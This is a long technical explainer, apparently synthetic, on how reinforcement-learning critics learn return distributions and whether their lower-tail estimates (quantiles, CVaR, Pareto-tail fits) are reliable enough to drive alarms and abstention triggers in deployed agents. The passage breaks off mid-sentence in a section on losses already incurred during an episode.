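# Using learned return distributions to detect tail risk in deployed agents

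## What is a learned return distribution, and what does its lower tail say?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from rewards, which are numbers that score what follows each decision. Engineers use it to control robots and vehicles, to trade, and to train language models. Most of these programs learn to predict how much reward they will collect on average. Some learn a return distribution, which predicts every total they might collect and how likely each one is. The lower tail of this distribution could serve as a warning. If the worst few per cent of predicted outcomes look bad enough, the program could stop or call a person before anything has gone wrong. It is hard to tell whether the lower tail is reliable enough for this, partly because the same numbers are used for several purposes with different requirements.

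### Agents, returns and averages

Researchers call the learning program an *agent*. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, which describes its situation (for example, a warehouse robot's position, speed and load), and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1:

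return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The return is random even when the state, action and policy are fixed, because rewards vary, the same action can lead to different states, and the policy may itself involve chance. Standard reinforcement learning averages over this randomness and keeps only the mean return, called the *value* and written Q(s,a). In 1957 Richard Bellman, whose equation for the mean still underlies most of the field, described the use of some average as "fairly unanimously accepted" (quoted in Bellemare's lecture slides, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*).

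An action's mean return doesn't show how bad its worst outcomes are. Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, and action B, which always returns 8. The mean of A is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so an agent that maximises the mean always chooses A and loses 20 about one time in twenty. An action that always returned 8.5 would have the same mean as A without the risk of that loss.

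### From the mean to the distribution

The *return distribution* is the probability distribution of the return from a given state and action, if the agent then follows a fixed policy. Learning it sounds much harder than learning a mean, since the agent would seem to need many complete runs from every state. Bellman's equation avoids that for the mean by looking only one step ahead:

Q(s,a) = E[R] + γE[Q(s′,a′)]

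Here E stands for the average, R for the reward of the present step, s′ for the next state and a′ for the action that the policy takes there. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the same equation with the averages taken out:

Z(s,a) = R + γZ(s′,a′)   (equality in distribution)

Z(s,a) is the random return, and Z(s′,a′) is the random return from the next step on. On the right side, the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows them are all random. The equals sign means that both sides take each value with the same probability, just as two fair dice have the same distribution even though they usually land on different numbers.

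The equation combines the return distributions of the possible next steps by multiplying their returns by γ, adding the reward, and mixing the results in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 and then, with equal chances, reaches a state where it takes A or one where it takes B, with γ = 0.9. The branch through A gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 or 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, and the branch through B gives 8.2. The return one step earlier is therefore 10 with probability 0.475, 8.2 with probability 0.5, and −17 with probability 0.025. The distribution still shows the small chance of disaster as a separate outcome at this earlier step, when a warning would be more useful, but the mean of 8.425 does not reveal it.

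A *distributional critic* is a learned model, usually a neural network, that predicts the return distribution for a given state and action. It normally learns by *bootstrapping*, which means training on its own prediction for the next state instead of the observed return. Prediction errors at later states can therefore affect its predictions for earlier states, along with the real risks.

Bellemare and colleagues trace the idea to papers that Jaquette, Sobel and White published between 1973 and 1988. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues used the name "distributional Bellman equation" for a version of Bellman's equation that works with probability densities, in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012, first presented in 2010). They were motivated by risk, since an agent that has the density of the return can compute whichever measure of bad outcomes the user cares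 about.

In 2017, Bellemare and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wanted instead to improve learning in general, and their agent, C51, set new records on a standard set of Atari video games. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, raised the median score by a further 33%. They also noted that C51 had done so well while still choosing the action with the highest mean. The method's first major success therefore did not depend on an accurate lower tail. The field's textbook, Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2023.

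### Measuring the lower tail

The *lower tail* is the worst few per cent of possible returns. If a model predicts costs instead of rewards, the worst outcomes are in the upper tail. To act on a tail, an agent or its operator has to reduce it to a single number, usually in one of two ways.

A *quantile* is the value that the return falls at or below with a stated probability α:

q_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

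In finance this is *value-at-risk*, though analysts there generally count losses instead of gains, which reverses the signs. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. One way to compute it is to average all the quantiles up to level α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(Z) du

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced the term for investment portfolios. Finance also calls it expected shortfall. Applied to the two actions, the measures disagree sharply:

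| Measure | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 8 |
| 10% quantile | 10 | 8 |
| 5% quantile | −20 | 8 |
| 10% CVaR | −5 | 8 |
| 5% CVaR | −20 | 8 |

The 10% quantile of A is 10 because the bad outcome has a probability of only 5%, so A looks safer than B by that measure. But the worst tenth of A's outcomes is half −20 and half 10, which gives a 10% CVaR of −5. An operator who watched only the 10% quantile would miss this danger. The 5% quantile does capture the loss, but it would also be 10 if the probability of losing 20 were 4.9%.

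The quantile also does not reflect how severe the losses below it are. If A's loss rises from 20 to 200, its 10% quantile is still 10, while its 10% CVaR falls to −95. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, moved from value-at-risk to expected shortfall in its 2016 rules on market risk to capture "tail risk". But CVaR depends most on the part of the distribution with the least data. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) points out that estimates of value-at-risk are statistically more stable, and that CVaR can do worse on new data if the model of the tail is poor.

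There is a trap in the formula, too. Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the quantile, which is correct only when returns vary continuously. For A, every return is at or below 10, so that shortcut gives 8.5, the plain mean, and the danger vanishes again. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, use a form that also holds when outcomes come in lumps, as they do in most learned critics:

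CVaR_α(Z) = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − Z, 0)] }

The maximum is where c equals the quantile, which is 10 for A. The formula then gives 10 − 10 × 0.05 × 30 = −5, as expected.

### Chance and ignorance

So far the example has treated the probabilities as known. An agent has to learn them, which adds a different kind of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the spread in outcomes that comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a coin to distinguish the odds of heads or tails on the next flip (aleatoric) from beliefs about whether the coin is fair (epistemic).

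A return distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues stress that Z describes the randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. They called it the "value distribution", which has caused some confusion. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) explains that "return distribution" is a better name because a value is already an average, so a distribution over values would express epistemic uncertainty about that average. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims to learn a distribution over values.

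Suppose action A returns 10 except for a 5% chance of a bad outcome. An agent that has tried A twenty times has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of never having met the bad outcome. If it has seen only tens, a critic that fits its data perfectly will predict 10 with certainty. The predicted lower tail then gives no warning of the bad outcome and doesn't reflect the agent's ignorance of it.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a critic's lower tail too low. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) argue that on inputs unlike the training data, the spread of a critic's quantiles mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because errors in the quantile estimates add to the spread. They proved that the variance of one network's quantiles is a biased measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and proposed training two networks and treating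 the disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. A low tail from a single critic may therefore mean that the situation is dangerous, or only that the critic was not trained on similar situations. Either warning might help someone decide whether to stop the agent, but the two problems have different remedies.

### Three uses of one number

A learned return distribution is *calibrated* when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 5% of returns fall below the predicted 5% quantile. How well calibrated it needs to be depends on how the lower tail will be used.

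Most research uses the tail to train a cautious policy, which picks actions by their CVaR instead of their mean. In the example, it picks B. Clements and colleagues penalized the spread of returns instead of using CVaR, and tested this on a small grid beside a cliff. A path along the edge had a mean return of 4.8, but wind there knocked the agent off with a probability of 5%. A longer path always returned 4. Agents that ignored risk took the edge path, while agents with the penalty learned to take the longer one.

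A designer can also adjust the agent's caution while it is running, without further training. For A, the CVaR at any level α above 0.05 is 10 − 1.5/α, which exceeds B's 8 only when α is greater than 0.75. With the same critic, the agent therefore chooses A when the operator sets α above 0.75 and B when α is lower. Caution can also depend on the reward collected so far. Lim and Malik keep a running total of it, since an agent that already has plenty can take more risk. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, used such a total to make one trained agent finish games of Pong with various scores that they specified.

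A *monitor* watches a running agent and raises an alarm when a score, such as the 10% CVaR, crosses a threshold. An *abstention trigger* goes further and makes the agent stop, ask a person or hand over to a fallback policy. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies the alarm idea to electricity networks, using separate aleatoric and epistemic scores from a return-based critic. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses a threshold to decide whether a policy can be deployed, though its score is the variance across several critics, not a lower tail.

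A critic can produce good cautious policies even when its lower tail is too inaccurate to use as an alarm. Suppose a critic puts the chance of losing 20 under action A at 1% when it is really 5%. Its 10% CVaR for A is then 7 instead of −5. An agent that chooses by CVaR still correctly prefers B, which scores 8, because it only needs to rank the actions in the right order. But a monitor with its threshold at zero would never go off, however often another agent took A. The monitor compares the CVaR estimate with a fixed threshold, so the estimate itself has to be roughly right.

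An agent can also learn caution from an exaggerated estimate of risk. In the cliff experiment, one penalised agent used the biased estimate of spread and overestimated the danger. It still learned the safe path, but later and after more falls than the agent with the better estimate. If a critic that exaggerates in this way were used as an alarm, it would raise false alarms, and operators would learn to ignore it.

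A correct tail also doesn't always lead to a cautious policy. Lim and Malik proved that the usual rule, which picks the action with the best CVaR at every step, can miss the best policy. In one of their examples, with numbers added, an episode pays 1 immediately with probability 0.8. Otherwise the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. At that point, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes pay nothing, so the rule takes the 0.01. Yet an agent that always gambles ends with nothing in only 4% of episodes, so its 10% CVaR measured from the start is 0.6, compared with 0.01 for the agent that plays safe. A monitor that uses the return from the present onward faces the same ambiguity, because a plan that was sound from the start may still reach a point where the outlook is poor.

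The critic also gathers little data about the states where an alarm would have to work, because an agent that has learned to avoid the cliff edge seldom goes there. The agent's good record is therefore weak evidence about those states. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, observes that practitioners nonetheless assume learned return distributions are accurate when using them for cautious policies and safety monitoring. This assumption did badly when Prasad tested it on small video games.

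## How does a critic learn the lower tail, and where do errors enter?

Prasad's poor results could have many causes, because errors can enter at nearly every stage of training. These errors are easiest to follow in a *quantile critic*, which stores m estimates for each state and action. Each estimate should approach a particular quantile of the return. The quantile levels are evenly spaced, with τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m) for the i-th estimate, so a critic with ten estimates covers the 5%, 15%, ..., 95% quantiles. Its predicted distribution gives each estimate probability 1/m.

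### One update, step by step

The standard training method is *quantile temporal-difference learning*. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, set out its update, which needs only one step of experience:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, where its policy picks action a′.
2. The algorithm takes the critic's own m estimates for s′ and a′ and turns each into a target, yⱼ = r + γθⱼ(s′,a′).
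3. For each estimate θᵢ(s,a), it finds the fraction of targets that lie below the estimate. It then moves the estimate by α × (τᵢ − that fraction), where α is a small step size.

Suppose the critic has ten estimates, its 5% estimate is 0, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. At the next state, one estimate is −20 and the other nine are 10. One target is therefore −17 and the other nine are 10. A tenth of the targets lie below 0, so the 5% estimate moves by 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.005.

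This rule takes small steps down the slope of the *quantile loss*, an error measure that treats the two directions of error differently. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τu when u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| when u < 0

At the 5% level, a target below the estimate pushes it down with a weight of 0.95, and a target above pushes it up with a weight of only 0.05. The pushes cancel when exactly 5% of targets lie below:

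| Share of targets below the estimate | Upward push | Downward push | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 | −0.050 |
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | +0.040 |

The size of the step doesn't depend on the distance to the target. A target of −1,700 would have moved the estimate by the same −0.005 as the target of −17. At that rate, the estimate would need 3,400 updates to fall from 0 to −17. This keeps learning stable, because a single extreme outcome can't shift the estimates much, but a critic can be slow to reflect a disaster it has already been trained on.

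### Quantiles, bins and flows

Dabney and colleagues built this update into a neural network called QR-DQN, which outputs 200 quantiles of the return for each action. The quantile levels are fixed, but the estimated return at each level can take any value, so the designer doesn't need to guess in advance how bad an outcome could be.

C51, the earlier agent from DeepMind, does the reverse. It fixes 51 evenly spaced returns across a preset range and learns a probability for each. Most targets fall between two of these returns, so C51 splits each target's probability between them, giving more to the nearer one. If the range runs from −10 to 10, a loss of 20 counts as a loss of 10, however often it happens. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a range that is too narrow cuts off part of the distribution and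 one that is too wide spaces the fixed returns too far apart.

Splitting probabilities between bins also creates artificial spread. In the same example the bins are 0.4 apart, so a return that is certain to be 0.2 becomes an even chance of 0 or 0.4, and each further step of bootstrapping can widen the distribution again. Rowland and colleagues point out that this error builds up even in an environment with no randomness, where a quantile critic would avoid it. One advantage of fixed bins for rare events is that C51 can assign a bin any probability, including 0.1%.

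The implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the quantile level as an extra input. Each training update draws random levels between 0 and 1, and after training a user can request an estimate at any level. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) estimates CVaR by drawing levels only from the bad tail of an IQN that predicts costs and averaging the predicted quantiles. But an IQN's estimate of the 0.1% quantile may rest on little training, since only one random level in a thousand falls that low. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that each IQN update still fits its quantiles to a finite set of targets that the network itself produced.

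Some newer critics use *flow matching*, a technique from image generation. Such a critic draws a random number from a simple distribution and moves it in small steps along a learned velocity field until it becomes a sample of the return. To train the field, the algorithm pairs a random starting number with a target return, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the direction from the starting number to the target. *Value Flows* (2025) trains such a critic to obey the distributional Bellman equation. The learned return distribution can take almost any shape, including one with several separate peaks.

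Flow critics usually pair starting numbers and targets at random, so the same starting number may lead to a low return in one update and a high one in the next. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the usual loss therefore does not limit the *Wasserstein distance* to the target. In its simplest form, this distance is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. They instead sort both sets and pair them in order, lowest with lowest. This helped substantially in their fixed-policy test, though the sorted flow only approached the accuracy of the older critics.

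Some flow critics don't predict a return distribution. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) explains that one of them, floq, averages its next-state outputs into a single number before it forms a target. Its outputs still vary with the random starting number, but this variation doesn't reflect the spread of possible returns, so a monitor that treated it as a measure of risk would be wrong.

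### What the convergence proofs cover

The theory is strongest for a fixed policy. Applying the distributional Bellman equation to two different sets of predictions reduces the Wasserstein distance between them to at most γ times its previous value. Dabney and colleagues proved that this also holds when each update keeps only m quantiles, if distance is measured as the largest gap between matching quantiles. Repeated updates therefore approach a *fixed point*, a set of predictions that another update leaves unchanged. Their proof assumed exact updates, but Rowland and colleagues proved that the sampled version also converges to fixed points with probability 1 if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Their proof requires rewards to have only a finite mean, while proofs for ordinary value learning typically require a finite variance too.

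There can be more than one fixed point. The earlier action A, for example, returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. A critic with ten quantiles has its lowest level at exactly 5%. Every value between −20 and 10 has exactly 5% of returns below it, so the upward and downward pushes cancel anywhere in that range. The estimate could settle at −15 or at 5, so chance during training would determine whether an alarm with a threshold of −10 ever went off.

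Even a unique fixed point usually differs from the true distribution. Suppose the next state is either X or Y with equal probability, and every return from Y is better than every return from X. The worst 5% of the combined returns is then the worst 10% of X's returns, so a critic that stores only 5% quantiles lacks the 10% quantile it needs for X. Storing more quantiles reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because no finite set of quantiles is always enough to compute the same quantiles one step earlier. The algorithm has to treat the stored quantiles as the whole distribution, and the resulting error carries into the next update.

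Rowland and colleagues bound the total effect. If returns lie between V_min and V_max, the average gap between the quantiles at the fixed point and the true ones is at most

(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ))

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, returns lie between −10 and 10, and using 51 quantiles bounds the error at about 1.96. In the worst case, all of this error is in the lowest 5% of the distribution, so the bound on the error of the 5% CVaR is 1.96/0.05, or about 39. This is almost twice the whole range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a CVaR error of at most 1 would take 2,000 quantiles. The bound is much tighter when randomness stops early in an episode, because later steps then add no projection error.

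Actual errors are often far below this bound, but a small example from the same paper shows how they can arise. It has two states, with rewards of 2 and −1, and a discount factor of 0.9. With only two quantiles, the critic puts half of the probability on a return of 20. The true return is below 20 with probability 1, because the agent would reach 20 only by collecting 2 at every step forever. This happens because the upper estimate θ becomes its own target, and θ = 2 + 0.9θ only when θ is 20. The other estimates bootstrap from it and become too high as well. With 100 quantiles, one estimate is still 20, but the rest fit the true distribution closely. If the signs of the rewards were reversed, the lowest estimate could get stuck at −20 in the same way, so the single lowest output of a quantile critic is a poor choice for an alarm.

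These proofs cover a critic that stores a separate table entry for every state and evaluates a fixed policy. Rowland and colleagues leave open what happens when the critic is a neural network or the agent improves its policy as it learns, and both are true of nearly every critic that an engineer might want to monitor.

### What practical training adds

When the policy changes, the true return distribution changes with it, sometimes abruptly, and the critic has to learn the new one. QR-DQN forms its targets from whichever next action has the highest estimated mean. Action A has a mean of 8.5 and the safe action B always returns 8, so slightly underestimating A's mean can switch the target from A to B. The 5% chance of losing 20 then disappears from the targets for every earlier state, and it returns when the estimates switch back. Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2017 that updates of this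 kind, unlike those for a fixed policy, don't always bring predictions closer together.

Flow critics face the same difficulty. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their use with continuously shifting returns as largely untested. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise in the targets by averaging over several possible continuations. In a controlled test, this cut the targets' mean squared error by 79.7%. But the continuations still come from the critic's own predictions, so averaging leaves any systematic error in place.

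Another error comes from smoothing the loss. The quantile loss has a sharp corner at zero, which Dabney and colleagues suspected would hinder a neural network. They replaced it with the *quantile Huber loss*, which uses squared error when the target is within a distance κ of the estimate and the usual linear loss beyond that. With κ = 1, the median score on Atari games rose from 199% to 211% of the human baseline. But minimizing squared error gives an average rather than a quantile, so the estimates no longer converge to the quantiles they are labeled as.

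How much this matters depends on the scale of the returns. If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and κ = 1, the estimate labelled 5% settles at about 5.45, close to the true quantile of 5. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every error falls in the squared region of the loss. The same estimate settles at about 0.187, so nearly 19% of returns fall below the critic's 5% estimate. An engineer who rescales rewards to make training easier can therefore change what the quantile estimates mean without noticing.

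Zhang and colleagues warn that projection and smoothing together can make the learned distribution collapse towards its mean. In their example, a chain of four states, the only reward comes at the end and is centred on −2 or 2 with equal probability. Nothing before it is random, so the first state should have the same two-peaked distribution as the last, but IQN's prediction for it had lost much of its spread. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a more extreme case with *expectiles*, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. A critic that treated its expectiles as sample returns soon predicted a single value with certainty.

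To counteract the collapse, Zhang and colleagues shift each target by an amount that depends on the quantile level. The simplest version adds ε(2τ − 1), which lowers the low quantiles and raises the high ones without changing the mean. This may well improve cautious policies. But the designer picks ε, and the added width isn't based on evidence about bad outcomes, so it doesn't make the 5% quantile more trustworthy as a probability.

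Designers also distort the distribution on purpose. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high by chance, and bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the more pessimistic one. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) uses the whole distribution from the critic with the lower mean as its target. This can hide a bad tail. Suppose one critic correctly predicts a 5% chance of losing 20, with a mean of 8.5, and the other predicts a certain return of 8. The rule selects the second critic's distribution because its mean is lower, and the target then omits the possible loss.

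*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov et al., 2020) pools the quantiles of several critics and drops the largest ones before forming a target. If the top 8% are dropped, the 5% quantile of what remains is the 4.6% quantile of the original. This shift is small, but bootstrapping repeats it at every step. For costs, the high values are the bad outcomes, so *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) drops the largest values from its reward critics and the smallest from its cost critics. Both methods make the predictions more pessimistic, which may offset an existing bias or produce false alarms.

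Keswani and colleagues' reward critics use the minimum of two estimates, while a single IQN predicts the costs. They decide how heavily to penalise the agent for unsafe behaviour using the CVaR of costs in recent episodes rather than the cost critic's CVaR, so that errors in the critic can't affect the size of the penalty.

### Too few outputs and too few bad outcomes

Even without all these distortions, a critic with 51 evenly spaced quantiles would have only three in the worst 5%, at levels of 0.98%, 2.94% and 4.90%, so its 5% CVaR would be an average of three numbers. Only one quantile lies in the worst 1%, so the 1% CVaR is that one estimate and can't show how much worse the losses beyond it are. QR-DQN has 200 quantiles, with ten in the worst 5% and two in the worst 1%.

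A critic that gives each of its M outputs equal weight can only represent probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) proves that no choice of loss can avoid this limit. With 51 outputs, the critic must assign a disaster with a true probability of 0.5% a probability of either zero or at least 1.96%, so the monitor either misses the danger or overestimates its probability by a factor of at least 3.9. The paper also proves that if the disaster's return is 100 below normal, there is always a case where the critic's CVaR is wrong by at least 24.5 at either the 0.5% or the 1.96% level.

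Their own critic learns a smooth density from which a user can draw as many samples as needed. On a test problem with a 0.5% chance of disaster, it estimated that probability far more accurately than critics with 128 equally weighted outputs. The density is hard to learn when outcomes form clusters that are far apart, as with a robot that usually finishes its task but might occasionally fall down the stairs. In such cases, they use the equally weighted outputs instead.

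Modeling a density or adding quantiles can't make up for missing experience. Among 2,000 observed returns, about 20 come from the worst 1% and about two from the worst 0.1%. Bootstrapping helps somewhat, because a bad outcome reached from many states informs the estimates for all of them, though the agent must still have encountered that outcome.

*Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from a fixed dataset, notes that such data may contain less information about the tails than live experience does. Its method trains several critics and lowers each quantile according to how much they disagree about it. This is more selective than one overall penalty, but critics may agree when they have all missed the same event.

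Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate tail either. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR at level ε is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the root-mean-square error over all the quantiles. For δ = 1, the bound is 3.2 for the 10% CVaR, 10 for the 1% CVaR and 32 for the 0.1% CVaR. The CVaR error can reach these values only if all the quantile error is in the tail. Much of it is likely to be there, because the tail has so little data.

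### Extrapolating with a Pareto tail

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that estimates events rarer than those in the data, such as floods worse than any on record. Its *peaks-over-threshold* method begins with a threshold u that only the worst outcomes pass, for example the 5% quantile. For each return Z below u, the shortfall is u − Z. If the threshold is extreme enough, the shortfalls of a wide range of distributions approximately follow the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

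P(u − Z ≤ x, given Z < u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger shortfalls become rare. When ξ is negative, there is a worst possible outcome. When it is zero, the distribution is exponential. When it is positive, the tail is heavy, so very large losses remain possible. After fitting σ and ξ to the moderately bad outcomes, an analyst can calculate quantiles and CVaR for much rarer ones.

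Suppose 2,000 returns have a 5% quantile of −10, which leaves 100 shortfalls, and the best fit is σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2. The standard error of the shape is roughly (1 + ξ)/√100 = 0.12, so values from 0 to 0.4 are all compatible with the data. Holding σ fixed, they lead to very different predictions for the worst return in a thousand:

| Shape ξ | 0.1% quantile | 0.1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −29.6 | −34.6 |
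| 0.2 | −39.7 | −53.3 |
| 0.4 | −57.3 | −97.1 |

The method gives an estimate where a simple count would have only two observations, but the estimate depends heavily on a parameter that 100 observations are too few to determine precisely.

The estimate also depends on where the analyst puts the threshold. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, explain that a threshold too close to the ordinary outcomes biases the estimate, because the Pareto formula describes only the far tail. A more extreme threshold leaves fewer observations. During training, the threshold has to be chosen again each time the policy changes, which rules out some more careful selection methods. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which builds on their method, reports that it showed most promise with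 scarce tail data and heavy-tailed losses.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the underlying theorem for independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Returns measured from successive steps of the same episode share most of their rewards, so they aren't independent, and a learning agent's returns don't come from one distribution. The theory also assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the moderate one. A delivery robot's late arrivals may follow a smooth curve, but we can't use them to estimate the chance that it hits a pedestrian. If rewards are bounded and discounted, there is a worst possible return, so a fit with a positive shape parameter will assign some probability to losses that can't happen.

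A Pareto tail can also be part of the critic itself, as in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023). *EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) adds one to a quantile critic for hedging options. It sets the threshold at the critic's 5% quantile and treats the 95% of the distribution above it as the body. It converts the critic's estimates below the threshold to shortfalls and trains an extra network to output the σ and ξ that fit them best. The network keeps ξ between 0 and 1, since the average loss would be infinite if ξ reached 1. To form its next targets, the algorithm draws samples from this Pareto tail and about nineteen times as many from the body, and computes r + γZ for each sample Z. It then updates the critic with the quantile loss.

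The extra samples provide more targets for training the low quantiles, and the agent had fewer extreme losses in simulated hedging. But the algorithm fits the tail to the critic's own estimates, not to observed returns, so it adds an assumption about the tail's shape but no new evidence. With 51 quantiles, it would estimate two parameters from three numbers, all of which might already be wrong.

The published loss also distorts the probabilities attached to the critic's quantiles. It averages the tail and body samples separately and then adds the two averages, so the tail gets half of the total weight instead of a twentieth. A critic that minimised this loss exactly would place its 5% quantile at the combined model's 0.5% quantile. That might make a trader usefully cautious, but an alarm set at that level would go off about a tenth as often as the nominal 5%, even if the model of the tail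 were perfect.

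## How can a tail estimate trigger an alarm, a fallback or a refusal to act?

A monitor has to reduce the predicted return distribution to a yes-or-no decision at every step. An abstention trigger must also hand control to a fallback that does better than the agent. Both can fail even when the critic is accurate, because the decision rule may use the wrong feature of the distribution or the alarm may come too late for any fallback to help.

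### Four trigger rules

The usual rules compare one number with a limit that the operator chooses. If Z is the return from the present state and action, the alarm goes off when

- q_α(Z) ≤ v, so a low quantile has fallen to the limit v
- CVaR_α(Z) ≤ v, so the average of the worst outcomes has fallen to the limit
- P(Z ≤ v) ≥ p, so a return at or below the limit is too likely
- Var(Z) ≥ σ², so the possible returns are too spread out

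The quantile rule and the probability rule are equivalent, because the α-quantile is at or below v exactly when the probability of a return at or below v is at least α. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses this link to get risk levels from a quantile critic. If the second-lowest of ten estimates, which represents the 15% quantile, is accurate and below the limit, the chance of a return below the limit is at least 15%.

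The rules disagree even in simple cases. In this table, v is 0, α is 10%, p is 1% and σ² is 25:

| Possible returns | 10% quantile | 10% CVaR | Chance of 0 or less | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, or −20 with a 5% chance (action A) | 10 | −5, alarm | 5%, alarm | 42.8, alarm |
| 10, or −50 with a 1% chance | 10 | 4 | 1%, alarm | 35.6, alarm |
| 10, or 40 with a 5% chance | 10 | 10 | 0% | 42.8, alarm |
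| Always −20 | −20, alarm | −20, alarm | 100%, alarm | 0 |

Variance counts distance from the mean in both directions, so a possible bonus of 30 sets off the alarm just as a possible loss of 30 does. It also misses a guaranteed disaster, which has no spread. CVaR at the 10% level misses the 1% chance of −50 because it averages that outcome with nine times as many ordinary ones. The probability rule catches it, but only because its level is 1% instead of 10%, and a quantile rule at 1% would do the same. At 1%, both rules rely on the part of the distribution that the critic learns worst. They also ignore how severe losses are beyond the cutoff.

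### Harms that the reward leaves out

None of these rules can detect a harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses points for delay, but loses nothing for hitting a shelf. Its lower tail consists of late deliveries, so a reckless shortcut makes the tail look better. Adding a small penalty for collisions may not fix this. If the penalty is 5 points, a run with one collision and one on-time delivery still has a return of 5, and an alarm set to trigger below 0 doesn't go off.

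Designers therefore often train a separate critic on safety costs and watch its upper tail. A sum of costs can have the same weakness as a sum of rewards if good moments offset bad ones. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues avoid this with a critic that predicts the worst moment ahead. They use a function h(s) that is negative while the agent is within its limits, approaches zero near them and is positive once the agent has crossed one. For a drone, h might measure how far it is tilting. The critic's training target is

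(1 − γ)h(s′) + γ max(h(s′), the critic's prediction for s′)

When γ is close to 1, this is nearly the larger of the next value of h and the worst value predicted after it, so a long stretch of safe flight can't cancel out one dangerous tilt.

### Losses already taken

A critic predicts what will happen from now on, but an operator often has a limit for the whole run. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that the two have different tails. Their simulated robots have a budget of 25 safety violations per episode. Suppose a robot has already used 20, and the worst tenth of its possible futures would add 10 more on average. A monitor that compares 10 with 25 stays silent, although the worst tenth of outcomes now averages 30. The alarm should instead go off when

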